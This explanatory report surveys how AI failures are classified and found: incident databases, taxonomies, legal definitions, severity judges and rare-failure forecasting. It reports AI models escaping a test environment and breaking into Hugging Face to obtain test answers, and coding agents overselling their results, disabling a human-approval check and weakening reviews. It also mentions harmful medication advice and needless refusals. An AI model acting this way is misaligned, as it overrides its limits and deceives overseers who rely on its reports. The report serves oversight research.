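Cemri and colleagues compared their full taxonomy with a flat list of codes, which tested whether grouping the codes helps rather than whether having more of them does. The full taxonomy sorts codes into three groups, depending on whether the fix lies in the overall system, in one agent's role, or in knowledge of the subject. They used both versions as feedback for a program that redesigns AI agents. The gains of 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points were inconclusive. The test sets for the redesigned agents contained only 30 and 40 problems, so each gain amounts to about one problem or less.

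Two of their other experiments varied the number of codes. In one, they built taxonomies from five to 40 transcripts. Five transcripts produced 13 codes and 40 produced 21, but agents redesigned with the 13-code list scored 60.0%, against 56.7% with the 21-code list. In the other, a program chose the best of five attempts at each task. Its accuracy stayed at 73.0% when they cut its taxonomy from 44 codes to five, although it relied mainly on general signs of trouble, such as the number of error messages.

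In the taxonomies whose frequencies Cemri and colleagues examined, the most common fifth of codes accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of all recorded failures. A developer who wants a better average score can therefore learn most of what matters from a few dozen transcripts. The average would barely change if the taxonomy had no category for a failure that occurs once in 2,500 runs.

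## How incident databases classify AI failures

Every event in an incident database was reported because somebody thought it was worth reporting, so there are no harmless conversations to sift through. A failure can still go unnoticed. Before anyone can chart AI incidents, the people who run the database have to decide what counts as an incident, when to count repeated events as a single incident, and which categories to use.

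### What counts as an incident

The editors of the AI Incident Database accept reports of near harms as well as harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which could easily have hurt someone. But the editors don't accept every worrying report. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors left these reports in the review queue because they knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified.

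McGregor and colleagues proposed a second tier of reports alongside incidents, called "issues", for alleged harms that haven't happened yet or that nobody has detected. They took the idea from computer security, which treats a flaw in web-server software separately from an actual leak of private data. The OECD has a similar category called "hazards". Suppose an auditor poses as a patient and a chatbot tells her to taper off her antidepressants. That would probably be an issue, because no real patient was at risk, so a count of incidents alone would leave it out.

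The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that each event gets the label most common among its articles. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the monitor classifies the event as a hazard, even if the third reports an injury. An event's classification can therefore depend on which details journalists chose to include.

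### What the law counts

Governments define incidents more narrowly because the definition determines what companies must report. Sidhu and colleagues compare several of these definitions. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened. Article 73 sets a reporting deadline of two days for the infrastructure cases, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

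California's SB 53, a law on the most capable general-purpose models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Most of its definition requires harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. But one clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

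The European and Californian definitions cover different failures. Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets followed the chatbot's advice and died of a stroke. Her death would fit the EU's definition, but would fit California's only if someone argued that bad medical advice amounts to a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. A model that hid its activities from its developer and hurt nobody might be reportable in California, but it wouldn't be a serious incident in the EU. If both governments published the reports they received, each could leave out failures that the other included.

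### When many events are one incident

Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders can't say exactly when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care. The editors could have recorded a separate incident for every family, but they recorded the whole scandal as one.

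McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" for failures that repeat. A variant is an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. Variants go under the original incident's number, which saves editors a lot of work. In the checkpoint example, the first confirmed misidentification would be an incident and every later one would be a variant.

Under this rule, the forty medication conversations would be one incident with 39 variants. If the chatbot gave the same advice 40,000 times, it would still be one incident, so a chart of incident counts couldn't show that the problem had grown a thousandfold. But scams by different criminals against different victims count as separate incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. It has separate entries for two Florida households that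 received AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs from scammers asking for vet's fees.

Editors don't always merge cases that involve the same chatbot. The same list has five separate entries that link ChatGPT to attacks or killings, presumably because the editors thought these cases differed enough, or mattered enough, to record individually. A count of chatbot incidents therefore reflects editorial judgement as well as the chatbots' behaviour.

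### What the main taxonomies divide

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same event differently. The main taxonomies sort incidents by different features.

| Taxonomy | What it divides | Examples of categories | Incidents labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | The harm | Physical health, financial loss, human rights | 214 of more than 750 in 2024 |
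| GMF | The system's goal, its method and the technical cause of failure | Face recognition; transformer network; distributional bias | 188 of more than 750 in 2024 |
| MIT | The cause (who, whether on purpose, and when) and the area of risk | Human or AI; misinformation; fraud | 988, undated |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed its taxonomy mainly to separate tangible harm from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights, often depends on social norms. The taxonomy also separates events that caused harm from near misses and issues. Its developers repeatedly refined the definitions and examples so that annotators would agree more often, but Paeth and colleagues say some disagreement remained.

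GMF stands for goals, methods and failures. Because news stories rarely explain why a system failed, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the text that supports it. A later editor can upgrade a guess when better information appears. GMF works badly for deepfake scams because the software usually does what the criminal wanted, so there's no technical failure to classify.

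The MIT taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers found in published documents. The taxonomy's causal part records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its domain part now has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database. The MIT taxonomy has come closest because a language model does the labelling. The model had processed every report in the database by April 2025, but editors have kept adding incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives domain counts from a later version of the MIT data that add up to 1,498 incidents. By mid-November 2026, the database had reached incident number 1828.

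### How the MIT tracker assigns labels

The labels come from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which Simon Mylius started. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it works. A Claude model reads every report on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns the MIT categories. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of the harm in each of ten areas based on CSET's taxonomy, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. For this step it gets only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. It also writes a short reason for every decision, so a person can check what went wrong.

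Spot checks in 2025 suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the model. After the reviewers settled their disagreements, the researchers compared eight models' classifications with the agreed labels.

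The reviewers disagreed a lot about severity, with an agreement of 0.31 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. But on the risk levels in the EU AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. Rewriting the instructions brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the human level of agreement on every taxonomy.

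This is weak evidence for trusting the labels on rare categories. Ten incidents can cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains, so at least fourteen went untested. The researchers also improved the instructions on the same ten incidents they used to measure the improvement, though they plan to check future versions on incidents set aside for testing. The test probably favoured the models too, because it compared them with a consensus, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the reviewers with each other before they had talked.

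Mengesha and colleagues tested a model on narrower topics, such as injuries from autonomous vehicles. In judging whether an incident fully matched that topic, the model agreed with people (average kappa 0.69) more than people agreed with each other (0.56). There were so few raters that the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result suggests a model can do about as well as people when the question is specific.

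### Why some categories are nearly empty

The labels put most incidents in a few subdomains. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for the five largest domains and the five largest subdomains, and subtracting the subdomain counts from the domain counts leaves few incidents for the other subdomains.

| Domain | Incidents | In its largest subdomains | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 193 fraud and targeted manipulation; 84 disinformation and surveillance | 6, for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
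| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 253 lack of capability or robustness | 8, across four subdomains |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 115 unfair discrimination | 104, across two subdomains |
| Misinformation | 109 | 105 false or misleading information | 4, for damage to the wider information ecosystem |
| Privacy and security | 76 | Not given | Not given |
| The other two domains together | 40 | Not given | Not given |

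The other eight incidents in the safety domain fall into subdomains that include AI pursuing its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities, the failures that many safety researchers worry about most. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* had never recorded more than three incidents in a year under socioeconomic and environmental harms, one of the two smallest domains.

In some categories these harms may be rare, but they may also go unreported. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. A company that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI, or may prefer to keep quiet. Some security problems are recorded instead in databases of software vulnerabilities, from which Lambros and Wilson drew 6,297 of their incidents.

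Other harms don't fit the idea of an incident. The MIT scheme includes the subdomains "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", which describe conditions that last for years rather than events with a date. The scheme was designed to classify risks that people had written about, and some of those risks would never produce a news story about a single victim. Paeth and colleagues say that harms spread across society are among the most important to identify and the hardest to index.

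An incident can also fit two categories and end up in the larger one. Atherton's list has a group for economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, with five incidents in three months, including alleged price-fixing by petrol-station software and an AI-assisted round of layoffs. Five is more than the tracker had recorded for the whole socioeconomic domain in any one year, though the comparison isn't exact because the periods differ. A model could reasonably file a case about scoring job applicants under discrimination rather than socioeconomic harm.

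Someone who wants to know why a category is nearly empty can look for its cases under neighbouring headings. One person could read summaries of all 253 robustness incidents in about a day, at two minutes each. If a dozen involved an AI system pursuing its own goals, labelling would help explain why that category has so few cases. If none did, the next step would be to check other databases and the reports that editors had rejected or filed as issues.

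A category with many incidents also needs checking. Of the 25 incidents in Atherton's group for political influence operations, at least 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local news to find more. Without that search, many of these incidents might have gone unnoticed outside Kosovo, but a chart by country would make political deepfakes look unusually common there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often something happens.

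### Coding the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they accessed solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. People could learn about this event without a taxonomy, but someone who later used a database to decide which risks deserve attention might see only its summary tables.

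The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) records the break-in under one number with 12 reports and shows no CSET, GMF or MIT labels. The table below gives a plausible coding under the MIT scheme. Its last column uses the older counts above.

| Heading | Likely code | Incidents already there |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Subdomain | AI pursuing its own goals | At most 8 |
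| Who caused it | AI | 699 |
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | 416 or 560 |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 22 |

In the domain table, the break-in would raise a count from 261 to 262, and nobody would notice. It would be much easier to find in the subdomain table, where a reader could read the whole category in a few minutes. The timing table would also make it easier to find. MIT counts a system as deployed once end users have it, and this was an internal test, so the break-in would join a group with only about 2% of incidents.

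Intent is harder to code because it is defined by whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The models were trying to get in, but OpenAI hadn't intended them to. The subdomain is also uncertain. MIT's description of AI pursuing its own goals includes reward hacking, which fits a model that breaks into a company to pass a test. A labelling model might still assign the break-in to "cyberattacks", which has only about six incidents but belongs to a domain for malicious actors. If it assigned the break-in to "lack of capability or robustness", it would be the 254th incident there.

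The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as tangible harm under CSET's taxonomy, since the company had to repair its systems and deal with the disruption. But a table of physical harm would omit it, because nobody was physically hurt, while including minor robotaxi collisions. GMF would classify the method as a language-model agent, and the technical cause might stay labeled "potential" until investigators agreed on it. A table of methods would list the break-in as one of many language-model incidents.

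The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem. Between 21 July and 6 September, it published at least ten entries wholly or partly about the Hugging Face break-in. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), cites disruption of critical infrastructure as the reason for the "incident" label. Four days later, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) cites harm to property and disruption. A September entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the break-in with a separate takeover of a programming site.

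A count of OECD entries would therefore overstate the number of break-ins, although the repetition might catch a reader's eye. A table by type of harm would show little unusual, because all three entries are coded "economic/property" and "reputational", which could equally describe a company that lost money because of a faulty chatbot.

The break-in might not appear in legally required reports. Under the EU's rules, the disruption to Hugging Face was probably not "irreversible", and its losses may not count as serious harm to property. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the rules likely don't apply in any case, because the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Nobody was killed or injured, so the most relevant clause in California's law is the one on deception. It exempts tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, but OpenAI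 was testing whether its models could hack, so the exemption may not apply. Lawyers could still dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether catastrophic risk materially increased.

Atherton's grouping may be the most useful summary for someone skimming the data. It puts the break-in among 11 incidents under "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". The group is mixed and includes a case where someone used Morse code to trick a trading bot into sending $200,000 in tokens. But a reader can read 11 titles in a minute, and the title of incident 1604 makes clear that it was serious.

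### Where "other" goes, and what revision costs

The causal part of the MIT scheme has an "other" option, but annotators rarely use it. On timing, for example, they classified only eight of the 988 incidents as "other". The seven domains have no such option, and the tracker requires the model to choose one of them, even for an unfamiliar failure. "Lack of capability or robustness" is broad enough to cover almost any case where an AI system didn't work properly, so it may be serving as an unofficial "other" category. The OWASP study, by contrast, treated "out of scope" as a correct classification for incidents that didn't fit any listed risk.

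Narrow categories go out of date faster than broad ones. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". The category "software error" would still apply, but it wouldn't be very informative. They ask whether any taxonomy can cover every incident without overlapping categories and still be detailed enough to be useful.

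The MIT scheme has already changed once in this way. The AI Incident Database displays a version with 23 subdomains, but the list in slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, also includes "multi-agent risks". The Hugging Face break-in, which involved many agents, could also be coded under that subdomain. Unless someone recodes older incidents, a chart of this subdomain will start at zero in the year of the change and then rise, whether or not such incidents became more common.

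Language models can recode incidents with little effort, and Mylius gives this as a main reason for building the tracker. The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. Every incident will then be classified the same way, but the new figures will no longer match those already quoted. Reclassifying can also create apparent trends. If the new model moved 5% of the 253 robustness incidents to "AI pursuing its own goals", it would add about 13 to a category that previously had eight at most.

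The published figures may contain a case of this confusion. On the AI Incident Database's own site, 42% of incidents are labelled intentional, compared with 51% on a page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Deepfake scams have become common, so new incidents could easily explain the rise. A change in the labelling model or its instructions could also contribute, and we can't tell from the two percentages alone. Running the old and new versions on the same few hundred incidents would show how much of a change came from the labelling. Drug regulators face a similar problem whenever MedDRA's publishers revise its terms.

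*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an existing taxonomy can leave out. It studies how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents, rather than the failures themselves. The researchers started with an MIT taxonomy of 23 kinds of response, compiled from 13 published frameworks. They collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases, took one news article for each, and had a language model extract the actions people took after the incident. The model proposed categories from these actions, and the researchers compared these categories by hand with the MIT list.

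The final taxonomy had 32 subcategories, including nine additions. Two of these, incident investigation and training and support, fitted under existing headings. The other seven needed new headings for product restrictions, legal action, money and markets, and denial. The existing frameworks described what a responsible organisation should do, so it's not surprising that they had no entry for denial. The nine additions received between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database.

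Those percentages probably overstate the gap. Popchanovska and colleagues say that several of the new subcategories partly overlap with old ones, so the original taxonomy could have captured some of these responses, though less precisely. News articles also cover lawsuits and public statements more than repairs that engineers make quietly. About 72% of the entries came from the OECD's monitor. The researchers used only one article per entry to stop heavily covered incidents from dominating, but this doesn't help when the monitor creates ten entries for one event.

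Still, the additions are large enough that anyone using the 23-category version would have had a poor picture of what usually follows an AI incident. Their labels would have looked complete as long as the model always assigned a category that roughly fitted.

### One standard or several taxonomies?

The break-in is a good reason to keep several taxonomies. It would be hard to notice if classified by MIT's domains, but would stand out if classified by its timing. A hospital could use CSET to find out whether patients got hurt, and an engineer could use GMF to find out why. Sidhu and colleagues think that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because companies must comply with them, but that different taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions.

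When a database uses several taxonomies, people have to apply each one. In 2024, volunteers and researchers had coded only about a quarter of the AI Incident Database with each of the CSET and GMF taxonomies, so a comparison between the two could use at most 188 incidents. Models reduce the work of labelling, but people still have to check the labels.

Supporters of a single standard want to compare incidents between companies and countries. Mylius told TIME that the database mixes very different technologies without a comprehensive structure, which makes trends hard to see. If two regulators use different categories, neither can tell whether a failure is becoming more common in both places. But a shared taxonomy would also give every database the same gaps. If every database had adopted the 23 response categories, none would have had a category for denial.

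Standardising what goes into each record would be safer than standardising the categories. In a talk at NIST, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) lists common data fields among the topics to work on. If every record stated which system was involved, whether it had been released, what it did and who was harmed, people could sort the records in new ways as new failures appeared. If a record leaves out the timing of an event, nobody can recover it later.

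Databases also need a shared way to mark records of the same event. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues proposed an identifier combining the issuing database, the incident number and the variant number. If the OECD's monitor used it, its entries on the break-in could all point to incident 1604, and an analyst could count them as one incident.

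## Finding severe failures without relying on category counts

A team that sorts its failure categories by size is ranking them by prevalence, which is how often a failure happens, and ignoring severity, which is how much harm each case does. Even if every incident database recorded the break-in at Hugging Face exactly once, no one could tell from that count how serious it was.

Suppose the 100,000 weekly conversations include five kinds of failure, and that one point of harm is as bad as wasting a minute of someone's time.

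| Failure | Cases a week | Average harm per case | Expected harm | Rank by count | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted answer | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Minor factual error | 1,200 | 4 | 4,800 | 2 | 3 |
| Needless refusal | 800 | 2 | 1,600 | 3 | 5 |
| Untested code reported as tested | 150 | 60 | 9,000 | 4 | 2 |
| User encouraged to stop prescribed medicine | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 5 | 1 |

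The medication failure has the fewest cases but accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected harm. Its average of 1,000 points is based on the assumption that one case in 100 leads to an illness worth 100,000 points. If only one in 1,000 does, the average drops to 100 and the failure falls to third place. The company can't use its transcripts to tell which rate is right, because they end with the advice. Still, the failure ranks first as long as its average harm is above 225 points, so a rough estimate may be enough.

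The two rankings also differ in real data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, used a model to judge 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software. In SWE-chat, a public collection that supplied more than half of the sessions, agents oversold their success in 34.7% of sessions and weakened a check on their work without permission in 14.7%. Severe cases were about equally common, at 1.8% of sessions for overselling and 1.9% for weakening checks.

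### Scoring every transcript for severity

Transluce's judge, Claude Opus 5, followed written instructions to decide whether each transcript showed the behaviour and whether it was severe. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that a person must approve changes, merged its own unreviewed code, and switched the rule back on. For every case marked severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

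With this approach, a single transcript can reach a reviewer without belonging to a large cluster. Clio's concern scores can't bring such a transcript to a reviewer's attention if the team only looks at cluster averages.

But someone must already understand why a case is serious. Transluce instructed the judge to mark a case as severe only on strong evidence in the transcript, and to treat unknown consequences as not severe. This reduces false alarms, but a judge following a similar rule would probably pass over the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, because her transcript doesn't show whether she stopped taking them. To catch cases like hers, the people who write the instructions would have to include what doctors know about untreated high blood pressure.

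Transluce also found omissions harder to catch than actions. The judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that an agent never started a required review. The researchers decided not to measure laziness, partly for this reason.

Averaging ratings from several models can also hide a failure that only one of them detects. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has several models review each transcript from its agent evaluations and rate their confidence in any problem from 1 to 10. It has reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. If one of three models gave a 10 and the others gave a 1, the average would be 4 and the detection would be left out. For severe failures, a team might prefer to read any transcript that one model is sure about.

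Teams also need labelled examples to measure how much their judges miss. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes 10,919 agent transcripts that METR released because such public examples were lacking. As the title suggests, some of the bad behaviour was prompted, and a judge that catches those cases may not do as well on natural ones.

### Counting only the severe cases

Once a team has severity scores, it can sort the severe cases by several facets and at several levels of a taxonomy. Harmless conversations then dilute the counts only if the judge wrongly marks them as severe, though the team still has to allow for multiple comparisons.

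When Transluce grouped the severe cases of weakened checks by user, one person's sessions accounted for 41 of them, almost half. The researchers suggest that this user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. An agent can't evade a review that nobody requires, so the overall rate of 1.9% depends partly on how many rules users set, which the total alone doesn't show.

Sorting by model was less informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 oversold its work in 62.2% of 37 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 17.4% of 46. Transluce warns against comparing these rates because people used the models for different tasks. An extra facet can show a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to read the transcripts to learn why the rates differ.

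### Searching for a described behaviour

A team that suspects a particular failure can search for it directly, for example with Transluce's tool Docent. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), so reading even a few takes a long time.

Transluce's *Search and clustering* explains Docent's original method. The user describes a behaviour, a language model checks every transcript for it, and Docent clusters the matches. Users who don't know exactly what to look for can start with something broad, such as "cases of cheating", and narrow it after seeing the first results. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. In the newer version, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the user's own coding agent plans the investigation, but a model can still check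 each transcript separately before another step groups the results.

Clio instead groups conversations before anyone looks for failures. If a search for advice to stop medication came first and returned 536 matches, as in the earlier labelling example, the clustering step would divide only those instead of all 100,000 conversations. The clusters would depend much less on the conversations' topics, because the model would have described the advice in each match.

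The search still depends on someone thinking of the behaviour. Docent also found a case where GPT-4o, after repeatedly failing a task, wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts". A broad search for strange behaviour might find that case, but nobody would think to search for that specific behaviour.

Examples can help a team write a better description, and the team could try to generate some with the model. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested ways of doing this in *PosteriorBench*. They collected a billion responses from a small model, 50 million to each of 20 prompts. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. The behaviours were simple enough for a program to check, such as using a profane word. They measured how closely each method's examples matched the ones the model produced naturally.

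No method was accurate with few model runs. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took few runs, but the examples were often unlike the natural ones, and they barely improved after about 100,000 runs. For example, a chatbot told to discourage people from taking medicine might bluntly order them to throw their tablets away. A search based on such replies could miss the gentler suggestion that a user knows her own body best. Training the model on natural examples did as well only after about a million runs, because someone first had to find those examples.

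### Reading what fits nowhere

If nobody can describe the failure, a reviewer can read a sample of the residual category or of the transcripts that a clustering algorithm left out as noise. A severity judge could rank the most worrying transcripts first, but it would have the same blind spots as before.

In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) found that language models struggled to identify errors in conversations when their instructions didn't mention those errors. The researchers' clustering method was up to 8 percentage points more accurate on unknown errors than the methods they compared it with, including one based on GPT-4o. Newer models may do better. The result supports looking for unfamiliar errors separately, but it doesn't show how many a person would find by reading a residual category. Cases that fit an ordinary category, as most of the forty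 do, would never reach the residual one.

A team also needs to know when it can stop looking for new kinds of failure. Good–Turing estimation can estimate the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind, but it assumes a fixed sample. A team that checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks low enough may stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit on this probability that stays valid however often the team checks it.

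Their method resembles a gambler repeatedly betting that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level, such as 10%. At the largest stake, the gambler's money grows by 10% after every session with nothing new and falls by 90% with every new kind of failure. The method averages over many stakes and starting points. If the gambler ends up with 20 times the original sum, the team can be 95% confident that the chance is below 10%.

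Li and colleagues tested this on about 5,000 SWE-chat sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. Getting below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a trusted label for whether it contained a failure. When a cheaper, less reliable labeller did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. That could suit a company with plenty of transcripts and few reviewers.

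A limit of 10% is very loose for rare failures. The medication failure occurs in 0.04% of conversations, so it could easily be among those the team hasn't found. The test also counted a trivial new failure the same as a dangerous one. A team could count only severe failures, since the method works with any consistent definition of failure, but the result would then depend on how the team judges severity.

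### Reading more where harm would be worst

Reviewers can also read more transcripts on subjects where a mistake would do the most damage. Of the forty cases, 34 were among 8,600 conversations about heart and blood pressure, mental health, diet or sleep. The other six were about household money or fiction.

If a reviewer reads 500 transcripts chosen at random from the whole week, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 18%. If all 500 come from the four health topics, the chance rises to 87%, but the reviewer can't find any of the other six. Reading 400 from the health topics and 100 from everything else gives an 80% chance and still allows the reviewer to find a case outside the health topics.

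To estimate the overall rate, the team has to correct for this uneven sampling. Each health case in the sample of 400 represents 21.5 conversations (8,600 divided by 400), while each case from the other 100 transcripts represents 914. If the sample included a single case about household money, the team would therefore estimate 914 such cases outside the health topics, when there are only six. Li and colleagues make this kind of correction, and they require a minimum level of sampling everywhere so that no case gets too much weight.

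### Forecasting failures before release

Before a release, a developer has only test results, which usually contain no cases of a very rare behaviour, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still succeed once in a million attempts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers found that, for large n,

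−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest test prompts.

For example, suppose Q is one in 10⁶ for 100 prompts and one in 10⁴ for 1,000 prompts. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. That gives exponents of about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, or probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. A prompt that works once in 60 attempts is a practical problem, even though no prompt in the original test had a probability near that.

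Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. In a smaller test with complete answers, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

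These are good results for a known danger, but someone has to name the behaviour first, and the test prompts have to resemble what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses this by using real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. They left out Temporary Chats and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone with a private question about antidepressants might well be in one of those groups.

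### A list of serious events

The European Medicines Agency publishes a list of important medical events, which are MedDRA terms for conditions that are usually serious, so drug regulators don't have to leave severity to each reviewer's judgement. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* (Valdiserra, Mores and colleagues, 2023) describes how Italy's medicines agency uses the list. Staff regularly receive a file with a row for each drug-event pair. Its columns show whether the event is on the list, how many reports there are, and whether that number is disproportionate. A pair qualifies if it has at least three reports and passes the confidence-interval test for disproportionality. Staff then prioritize serious and unexpected events.

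In December 2020, four reports linked obinutuzumab, a leukaemia drug, to disseminated intravascular coagulation, a dangerous disorder of blood clotting. The odds of the disorder appearing in a report were about 214 times higher for obinutuzumab than for other drugs. All four reports came from one haematologist in Rome, whose patients had abnormal blood tests but no symptoms and recovered. This combination of drug and disorder got priority because the disorder is on the list and wasn't in the drug's product information. In February 2022, European regulators added the risk and a special warning to the product information.

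The list affected the order in which staff looked at the pairs, but the statistics determined which pairs qualified. This pair wouldn't have qualified with only two reports. A list for AI could require only one case before someone reads the transcript. Regulators need several reports partly because it's hard to tell whether a drug caused an illness, whereas one transcript can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

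The legal definitions of serious AI incidents would be a starting point, but they mostly describe outcomes, such as a death, that a transcript rarely shows. A list for reviewers should describe conduct, which could include encouraging someone to stop prescribed treatment or hurt themselves, deleting data without permission, switching off a safety check, entering a computer system outside the assigned task, and hiding any of these from the developer. Most such cases would be near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

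Developers would be the first to see new candidates for the list, but a company that kept its own list could leave out failures its models often produce. A public body such as CAISI could keep a shared list, with doctors and other specialists advising on their fields, and revise it on a schedule as MedDRA's publishers do. Companies would apply it to their own transcripts. The list would still contain only failures that someone had recognised as serious, so it might not have included flattery before April 2025.

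### When people report the failure

People sometimes report problems that automated monitoring has missed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, a finding that Sidhu and colleagues cite. For Microsoft's other cloud services, the figure was 13.7%. The people included engineers as well as customers, and they raised fewer false alarms than the monitors did (6.6% against 11.0%).

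Most of these incidents had little to do with the content of a model's output. In a sample of high-severity cases, 49.8% involved poor performance, such as slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, including faulty content filters. Almost half of the services were in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, so the figure may be lower today.

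The 38.3% is also a share of reported incidents only, so it doesn't show how many went unreported. Customers are much more likely to notice an outage than a wrong answer, and Potts and Sudhof found that chatbot users often give no sign that anything went wrong.

### A day's reading

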